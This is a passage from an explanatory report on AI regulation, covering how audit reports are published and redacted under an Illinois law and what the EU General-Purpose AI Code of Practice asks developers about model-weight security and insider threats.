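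The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows. The report must explain the auditor's method, so a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor tested any access controls or only read the policies. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, so the law does not require anyone to audit staff access to customers' prompts.

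The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and protect unreleased weights through measures such as access control and encryption. Developers report on these measures to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator has information about weight security that customers lack. Like the Illinois law, the chapter is about dangerous models, so a bank could not use it to demand a test of the log of who has read the bank's contracts.
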